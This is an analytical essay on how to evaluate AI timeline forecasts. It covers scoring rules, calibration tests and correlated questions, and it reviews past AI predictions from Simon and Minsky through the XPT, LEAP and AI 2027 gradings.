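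The Brier score reflects both calibration and refinement, which is how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. If 12% of the countries on a list will acquire nuclear weapons, someone who says 12% for each of them is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which countries are more likely to do so. On the nuclear questions in that study, specialists and other forecasters were almost equally well calibrated. The specialists' better average score, 0.034 against 0.057, came mostly from knowing which countries were more likely to acquire the weapons. Someone forecasting AI could likewise have excellent calibration and know very little about AI.

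### Two forecasters and one outcome

Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036, and forecaster B gives it 10%.

| | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Difference in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2036 | 0.36 | 0.81 | A gains log₂(40/10) = 2 bits on B |
| AGI doesn't arrive | 0.16 | 0.01 | B gains log₂(90/60) = 0.6 bits on A |

A would gain more from being right than B would, because AGI would surprise B more than its absence would surprise A. A's average logarithmic score is better than B's if the real chance of AGI is above about 23%.

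But there will be only one outcome. If A is right that the chance is 40%, B still has a 60% chance of getting the better score. Someone who initially found the two figures equally credible should end up 80% confident in A's if AGI arrives, and only 60% confident in B's if it doesn't. If A is right, it would typically take about ten independent events of this kind for the evidence to favour A by 20 to 1.

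The result also depends on the deadline. If AGI arrives in January 2037, B scores better on the 2036 question, though most people would probably think A had understood the situation better. Scoring each forecaster's whole distribution of dates avoids this problem, but there is still only one arrival date to score it against. Until AGI arrives, B will have the better record whichever of them is right, because every deadline that passes favours the forecaster with the longer timeline.

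A score also doesn't measure the quality of a forecaster's reasoning. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of getting the bomb. They disagree about both probabilities but will receive the same score whatever happens. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so both would have scored badly. Similarly, A's 40% could come from a good understanding of AI research or from two large mistakes that cancel out.

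### Tests that don't have to wait for AGI

The outcome is distant and would be weak evidence of calibration, so people who want to judge AI forecasters have to use substitutes. Each substitute depends on an assumption that could be false.

A forecaster's revisions can reveal a problem before the forecast resolves. A good forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month raises it now, so changes in their probabilities should be unpredictable. Someone who keeps revising the chance of AGI by 2036 in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence. This test works only if the revisions come from news about AI and not from a changed definition of AGI.

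It works on the probability of a fixed event, and people often misapply it to medians. Consider a forecaster who gives AGI a constant chance of about 16% a year. Their median is always four years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI. That can look like endless postponement, but the forecaster has done nothing wrong. At the start, they give AGI an 82% chance of arriving within ten years. After a year without it, nine years remain and the chance is 79%. Had it arrived during that year, the chance would have jumped to 100%. Averaging the two possibilities gives the original figure:

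16% × 100% + 84% × 79% = 82%

Kokotajlo moved his dates later during 2025. In 2026, AI Futures Project moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, so his dates haven't drifted steadily in one direction. Sarma and colleagues call the 2025 revision a healthy sign that he responds to evidence, but he has made too few revisions for us to conclude much.

The AI Impacts medians look worse. Each survey has given an earlier date for HLMI than the one before, although a median should normally move slightly later as time passes without the event. This suggests AI researchers kept underestimating progress. But different people answered each time, and three random changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

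Revisions can also be too large. If someone starts at 50%, the squares of all their changes, including the last one to 0% or 100%, should add up to 0.25 on average. A person who swings between 40% and 60% adds 0.04 with each swing, so after six swings the total is already 0.24. Abram Demski said his median moves by decades depending on whom he has talked to lately, so he might well fail this test.

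We can also check whether the answers a person gives at the same time contradict each other. Tetlock and colleagues asked for the chance of each event within 5, 10 and 25 years. If the risk in each period is f, the risk over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 20% risk in each five-year period therefore implies 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people who gave 10% or more for five years raised their answers too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate on the nuclear questions.

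For AI, the yearly chance may well rise or fall, so a forecast that departs from this formula isn't necessarily contradictory, but one that gives AGI a lower chance by 2040 than by 2035 is. The gap between question formats in the AI Impacts surveys suggests that many researchers would contradict themselves if they had to answer in both. But the test assumes that consistent people are more accurate, and it's easy to be consistent, for example by answering 0% to every question.

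When a question has no answer yet, forecasters can predict what another panel will say about it. They get their scores within weeks, and if they think the panel is careful, their best strategy is to work out the truth themselves. This method assumes that the panel's answer will be close to the truth. If the panel is badly wrong about AGI, the forecasters who best understand its mistakes will get the best scores. A forecaster with a short median could score well by predicting that the panel will say 2050, and we still wouldn't know whether the short median was sensible.

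A and B could also look for an earlier event that they disagree about. Suppose A gives a 70% chance that AI will reliably finish month-long software projects by the end of 2028, and B gives 30%. One of them will gain 1.2 bits on the other within about two years. The result bears on the 2036 question only if the milestone makes AGI by 2036 more likely. The research organisation Rethink Priorities points out that extrapolating from short-term forecasts partly replaces the original problem with the problem of predicting which milestones matter and how much.

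Good milestones are hard to find, and even one of the strongest cruxes from the 2023 collaboration on AI risk would barely have narrowed the disagreement. Milestones are also easy to explain away afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues therefore want rival schools to write down in advance how likely each result is on their view, and how far it would change their minds. If one side gives a result a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%, observing that result should multiply the odds in favour of the second side by five.

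Grading a scenario such as *AI 2027* applies the same idea to many milestones at once. It assumes that a scenario whose early steps happen on schedule will probably stay on schedule. A scenario's authors don't expect every step to come true. If there are ten independent steps, each with a 70% chance, they should expect about seven to happen, and the chance of all ten is only about 3%. A few failures therefore don't indicate overconfidence, and a perfect grade would suggest that the authors had been too cautious.

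A forecast's grade also depends on how the grader interprets its claims and which measures the grader uses. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses the predictions in a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The grader read ambiguous claims as a careful reader would have in 2024, and admits that this choice had a real effect on the essay's one "Wrong" verdict. When AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, a reader objected to its choice of measures. He gave less weight to a coding benchmark, partly because one model's time horizon on it fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when software maintainers judged the work instead of an automatic grader.

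### How many resolved questions it takes

The most direct substitute is to collect a forecaster's 80% intervals for AI questions that have already resolved and count how many contain the answer. If the forecaster answers in good faith, this count tests the kind of overconfidence that critics of short medians usually have in mind. The count alone isn't enough, because anyone can reach 80% by giving eight absurdly wide intervals and two absurdly narrow ones.

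Suppose we want to distinguish a forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the answer 80% of the time from one whose intervals contain it only 60% of the time. On ten questions, the first should miss about two and the second about four, a difference that luck can easily produce. On 30 questions, they should miss about six and twelve. If we call anyone with ten or more misses overconfident, we will wrongly label the first forecaster 6% of the time and correctly label the second 82% of the time. Distinguishing 80% coverage from 70% with similar reliability takes about 110 questions.

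These numbers are based on the assumption that the questions are independent, meaning that a miss on one doesn't make a miss on another more likely. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* casts doubt on this even for forecasts on a range of topics, citing predictions from 2015 that the pandemic later upset. Misses on AI questions have an even more obvious common cause, the pace of AI progress. If progress is faster than a forecaster expected, their forecasts for the coding benchmark, the mathematics benchmark and the revenue of AI companies will probably all be too low in the same year.

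A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would be as informative as n correlated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between a miss on one question and a miss on another.

| Correlation | 30 questions are worth | 1,000 questions are worth | The most any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
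| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

So with a correlation of only 0.05, no number of questions would provide as much information as 30 independent ones. Nobody has a reliable figure for AI questions, but 0.05 seems low for events that depend heavily on the same few companies and methods. A forecaster who answers 50 questions about AI in 2026 correctly may have been right about little more than how fast AI progressed that year.

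Comparing two forecasters on the same questions doesn't solve this, because whoever expected faster progress will win nearly all of them in a fast year and lose nearly all in a slow one. Asking about other subjects helps. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. But the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and accuracy on those subjects is less relevant to AGI.

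Repeating the questions every year also helps, because each year may bring a new surprise about the pace of AI. If each year brought one independent surprise, a panel that began in 2025, as LEAP did, would have 30 by 2055. The answers from LEAP's experts imply a median date for AGI of about 2058.

### Whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts

Even a perfect record of forecasting next year's benchmarks would not show that someone can forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues warn that a person may be well calibrated on a precise question with a close deadline and poorly calibrated on when AI will reach human level. They also note that there is no evidence on whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential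 risk forecasting tournament?* that the link between short-range and medium-range accuracy is still an open question, which it hopes to answer once its questions about 2030 resolve.

Muehlhauser looked for evidence in old forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but could learn very little from them. Many were too vague to judge, and few included probabilities. There was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether a correct one had been difficult. He then commissioned a new study of such forecasts, but it also had problems. For example, it counted a 1975 forecast of the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985 as 13 years off, because the stations had already had those antennas in 1972.

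The best evidence Muehlhauser found came from Tetlock's earlier research on political experts. He looked up the scores and found that accuracy declined less on longer forecasts than he had expected, though people often cite the research for the claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years, and Tetlock has said so himself. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points on forecasts one or two years ahead, and about 16 points on longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead. On the longer forecasts, the experts were also about a fifth worse at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. They stayed about as well calibrated mainly by making less informative forecasts.

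Open Philanthropy also reproduces results from the Good Judgment Project, the tournaments in which Tetlock's team identified superforecasters. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did little better than chance at picking the more likely side. Superforecasters did much better, and were roughly as accurate a year before the close as four months before it. This suggests that their skill fades slowly, but these results cover only about a year, which is much shorter than a decade.

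Tetlock and colleagues have since tested forecasts over a much longer period. They asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which national borders would change. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists clearly beat the other forecasters, who were also well educated. They also beat a formula that used the true rate at which countries on the list went nuclear, which nobody could have known at the time. When specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. When Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated those errors, border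 forecasts looking just over 50 years ahead were no better than always answering 50%.

One explanation, which *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* suggests in a commentary on the study, is that nuclear proliferation is a much more technical subject. Tetlock and colleagues add that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb far better than anyone understands what it takes to move a border. AGI is technical too, but its specialists don't know what it takes to build it, so in that respect they are closer to the border specialists.

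The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues draw only modest conclusions from it. They asked about things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance, and 65% of the answers were 0%. Participants spent about a minute on each country. AGI within ten years would be a sudden change with no precedent, so success on these questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting it.

A good record can also depend on a rare disaster not having happened. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years on average, while the others gave it 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better, with an average logarithmic penalty of 0.09 against 0.21 (in natural logarithms, averaged over the 10-year and 25-year forecasts). Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' penalty would have been 3.21 and the others'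 2.63. A single event would have put the specialists behind by nearly five times the lead they had gained from 25 years of peace. Superforecasters who gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 are in the same position, because they will look slightly better than their rivals each year that it doesn't arrive and much worse if it does.

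## How past AI forecasts have turned out

Early AI researchers expected human-level machines decades too soon, whereas recent forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Critics of short median forecasts cite the early errors, and defenders cite the recent ones. But the recent errors don't offset the early ones, because the early forecasts were about when human-level AI would arrive, while most of the recent forecasts that can be checked are about test scores and revenue.

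### The optimists of 1956 to 1973

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

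Muehlhauser (2016) examined for Open Philanthropy the common view that AI is prone to hype and that any new forecast needs a large discount. He put the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and found that later accounts often exaggerate it. Minsky, for example, said that a magazine had misquoted him. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, claimed only that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language. People often say that they expected to solve AI in that time.

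Simon's twenty-year forecast is harder to excuse, because he was as well qualified as anyone to make it and his deadline passed 41 years ago. His error is a good reason not to accept a short median on a researcher's authority alone. It is a weaker reason to reject one based on measurements of what AI can do, since Simon had hardly any such measurements.

### Ninety-five predictions and three bar charts

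The best-known systematic study of predictions about human-level AI is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which covers 95 of them. It uses a database that researchers at the Singularity Institute compiled from writings since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala wanted to know whether experts made better predictions than journalists and amateurs.

The predictions came in many forms, so Stuart Armstrong went through them himself and reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint when a prediction gave a range, and the median expert's prediction when a source reported several. If a prediction covered only a partly intelligent machine or only a superintelligent one, he used its date unchanged. Some phrases required judgement. For example, "within thirty years" could mean a range with a midpoint of 15 years or a deadline of 30.

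In the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied, experts disagreed widely, and many of their dates were fifty years apart. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had put AI a similar number of years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from both non-expert predictions and past failed ones.

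"Indistinguishable" here means that three bar charts look alike, which could happen with samples this small even if the groups were quite different. The share of predictions in the 16-to-25-year band was 34% for experts and 39% for non-experts, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points lower for non-experts to 26 points higher. Predicting similar waits doesn't imply similar accuracy either, because accuracy also depends on when the prediction was made. A prediction of 20 years was wrong in 1960 but could have been right in 2012. Armstrong and Sotala accept that the experts might be more accurate.

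The 15 failures are also less damning than they seem. Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so any prediction that had come due by then was necessarily too early. The other 80 predictions had not yet come due.

The data give little support to the popular accusation that AI researchers predict human-level AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Of 55 predictions where the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death.

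Armstrong and Sotala's better argument, which doesn't depend on the charts, is that experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI don't find out at all. They also distinguish progress that takes mainly effort, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs new insights. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann Hypothesis, and they took its age as a hint that it probably wasn't about to be solved. The proof that Claude reportedly helped to find came 14 years later. So the difficulty of predicting insights can make a forecast too late as easily as too early.

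### When forecasters started to be too slow

Some forecasts from the late 2010s put AI milestones too late, and others put them too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an earlier survey in which AI researchers had predicted dates for 32 milestones, and judged the predictions about right overall. The researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, and it could do so by 2021. But they expected it to beat the best Angry Birds players in 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and it had done neither.

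The forecasting site Metaculus has a similar early record. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions from July 2021. That analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

In 2022 and 2023, language models improved faster than most experts expected, according to a post the journalist Kelsey Piper co-drafted. The clearest evidence comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group of forecasters had assigned to the eventual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

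| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. Each of the four results alone multiplies the odds in favour of the experts' view by two to four. Together they would multiply the odds by about 65 if they were independent, but all four depended on the same rapid progress in language models, so the combined factor is probably closer to that of a single result.

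The forecasters who underestimated AI progress greatly overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology. Experts' optimism about their own field therefore doesn't reliably make their forecasts more accurate.

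The typical individual in the tournament also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The algorithm had some advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Still, the result supports using trends such as METR's for near-term forecasts, but it doesn't show where on the trend AGI lies.

The failures of past AI forecasts influenced some later forecasters, perhaps too much. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists the reasons that teams in the XPT tournament gave for late dates, including the poor record of earlier AI forecasts and wrong predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

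### Todd's review and the expert panel

More questions have resolved since then, many of them from the institute's expert panel, LEAP. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave in August and September 2025. Todd joined the panel that August, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts and his own with what happened.

| Question | What the groups expected | What Todd expected | What happened |
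|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly less than Todd | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score on hard problems, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert); average superforecaster and public forecasts were also well below Todd's | 23% | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
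| AI companies' annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's own figure of 40.7% for the end of 2025 agrees with Todd's.

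The outcome on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, is less certain. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* puts GPT-5.2's score at 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd says that AI had reached 53% by the end of that year, but the benchmark's problems change over time, so the two figures may come from different sets. The third-quarter set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five of them, and 53% would be eight. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2's five was therefore a smaller advance than the jump from 7% to 33% suggests. Even so, the experts' forecast of 14% was too low, and AI reached the 33% they forecast for the end of 2030 about five years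 early.

Todd describes the row on work as a share of tasks, but the panel's question was about working hours. LEAP's starting figure was about 4.1% of US working hours in November 2024, so a forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 implied no growth in a year when AI companies' revenue grew several times over.

Members of the public predicted the slowest growth in time horizons. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the panel's spring 2026 survey began, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2037. Reaching eight hours that late would mean one doubling about every four and a half years, while METR has measured a doubling time of four to seven months.

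Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, and most of the table supports him. But he reviewed the forecasts before most of their deadlines had passed, which favours his conclusion. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low by April, but not too high until December. Todd says that his $225 billion may prove too high. The results for 2030 forecasts are even more one-sided, because the only ones with a clear result by 2026 are those that AI has already overtaken.

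The biggest misses were in mathematics, and they are too large for this to explain. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The following year, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians haven't yet validated it, which Todd says could take years. If it holds up, the median forecast from 2024 was about 28 years too late.

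### A survey whose deadlines have all passed

Looking only at questions whose deadlines have passed is one way to avoid the bias towards early results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how well 421 people forecast, at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, where AI would be by the end of 2025. Most were junior AI professionals, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they are a fair sample of people with short medians.

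| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
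| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Here two forecasts were almost exactly right, three were too low and two were too high. The errors were much less lopsided than those in Todd's review, perhaps because the respondents were unusually optimistic about AI.

Timing also helped make the FrontierMath forecast nearly perfect. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the best score had already passed the median pre-announcement forecast by the end of 2024, a year before the deadline.

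The respondents' forecast for the software benchmark may have been less wrong than it looks. Epoch AI thought only 5–10% of the benchmark's problems were faulty, so it doubted that they had held scores down. OpenAI later audited the problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them. Those faulty problems make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored less than 88%.

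The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Part of the reason is that the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19 billion.

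### How fast *AI 2027* is coming true

*AI 2027* was easier to test than most forecasts because it described events month by month. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment, estimated that progress on quantitative measures during 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

That average covers very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than forecast. The forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of their model, or 0.66 times the pace of their originally published curve, which contained an error.

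The result also depended on how the authors combined the predictions. The mean of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they considered less informative. They thought most of the scenario's non-numerical predictions were on schedule. However, the leading American companies were within about two months of each other, while the scenario had the leader three to nine months ahead.

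Todd reports that the pace had risen to 70–90% by October 2026. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually around $65 billion.

In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70–90%, the period would start between March and October 2027 and end between spring 2028 and early 2029. The AI Futures Project expects somewhat later dates than these because it thinks growth in computing power and research staff will slow. When it adjusted the 65% estimate for this slowdown, the period became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

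A pace below 100% doesn't show that the authors were overconfident. They built the scenario around Kokotajlo's most likely year, which was earlier than his median, so he should have expected events to run behind it.

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its central year was 2027 and Kokotajlo's median was 2028. The midpoints of those years were 27 and 39 months away, so events would arrive at his median if they moved at 27/39, or about 69%, of the scenario's pace. The measured pace of 65% was very close to that, and a pace of 70–90% would be faster than his median implied. The agreement might not last, because the scenario's hardest steps are still to come.

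### Company leaders

Todd found that company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly so. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a good estimate would have been six to 18 months. LEAP's forecasters were much more cautious than the leaders, and on most of the questions in Todd's review, events moved faster than they had predicted.

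Amodei's forecasts about programming fit Todd's rule fairly well. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In June 2026, 15 months later, he said AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies, which is a weaker claim about a smaller group of programmers. Elon Musk did worse. In April 2024 he said AI smarter than the smartest human would probably exist in 2025, or within two years, but no such AI existed by either date.

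In July 2025, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to correctly predict how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". By October 2026, Todd says, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

If Todd's rule also applied to longer forecasts, Amodei's January 2025 forecast of "two to three years" would become two to nine years, or 2027 to 2034, all of which would still have counted as short. But a rule that works for new products and test scores over six months may fail for human-level AI over three years. Both of Simon's forecasts were off by more than a factor of three.

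### Too slow is not the same as too sure

Expecting slower progress than actually occurs is a bias, which is a separate fault from overconfidence.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, found good evidence of overconfidence before any of the answers were known. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), he asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, many of them as 90% intervals. One question was what share of the contestants in a programming competition the best AI system would beat. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025), he points out that no single answer to this question lay inside more than half of the readers' intervals, so at most half of the readers could be right, whatever happened.

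Carlini says the pattern held for every question, so the readers can't have been calibrated as a group. Seeing it on one question would be weak evidence, since well-calibrated people can occasionally all be surprised together. Anyone could have answered "between 0% and 100%" and been certain of being right, but readers who expected AI to take everyone's job and readers who thought it a passing fad both gave narrow ranges.

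The question format may have made Carlini's readers seem more overconfident than they were. Matthew Mandelkern and his co-author note that people seem far more overconfident when they give intervals than when they express uncertainty in other ways. They suggest that people asked for an interval try to be informative, so they give up some accuracy for a more precise answer. A policymaker who reads such an interval would still be misled, though, and most published AI timelines come as intervals.

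Both the superforecasters and the experts in the 2022 tournament expected slower AI progress than occurred. The superforecasters were also too sure of their forecasts, while the experts' uncertainty was wide enough to cover most of the results. An 80% interval leaves out the top 10% of a forecast. If the probabilities in the earlier table are the chances of a result at least that good, three of the four results fell outside the superforecasters' 80% intervals, and only one fell outside the experts'.

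Todd may belong with the experts. He could check five of his forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his intervals, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than he forecast. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time.

Todd's review suggests that long median forecasts may be too long. Carlini's exercise is a reason to distrust a narrow interval around any median, including a short one.

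### From test scores to arrival dates

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring that people who underestimated test scores have also put AGI too late.

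People can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over how strongly a benchmark score indicates progress towards HLMI, so a surprisingly high score might not narrow it. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and how much risk they expected from AI by 2100.

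The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The best evidence against him is AI revenue, which has grown faster than even optimists forecast. Evidence from the wider economy supports him so far. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. So the view that AI will transform the economy slowly hasn't yet been refuted, even if the people who hold it forecast far lower test scores than AI achieved.

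Todd's account of his mistakes also shows that the scores provide little independent evidence. AI started improving faster in 2024. In early 2025 he didn't know whether this would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. The faster pace continued, which made several of his forecasts too low for the same reason. He had also underestimated how quickly low scores rise on a steady trend. He says a jump from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

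The reviewers of these records also have views about timelines. In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and also helped Epoch AI write up the 2025 survey. They published their figures and reported several results that went against them, so there is no obvious sign of cheating. The choice of questions matters more. About half of the 2025 survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, where progress has been fast. A survey about household work such as laundry might have found that forecasters were too optimistic.

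The LEAP experts' answers implied a median date for AGI of around 2058, which is 32 years away. If the experts are too slow and AI needs only half as long as they expect, the median moves to 2042, which still isn't short. To bring it within ten years, we would have to divide the wait by more than three. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too slow by a factor of about five, since he expected AI to reach 97% after 64 months and it reached 94% after 13. Applying that factor to the LEAP median would give 2032, but the 2025 survey's FrontierMath forecast needed no correction.

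It is unclear which date to correct, because superforecasters gave different answers to related questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put "advanced AI" at 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn a difficult Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. The same group gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. But in a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance that AI could cheaply replace all human labour by 2070. Hadshar describes the forecasters' views as apparently inconsistent. Some of the gap comes from the different definitions, but in that case an error on one definition is weak evidence of the size of the error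 on another.
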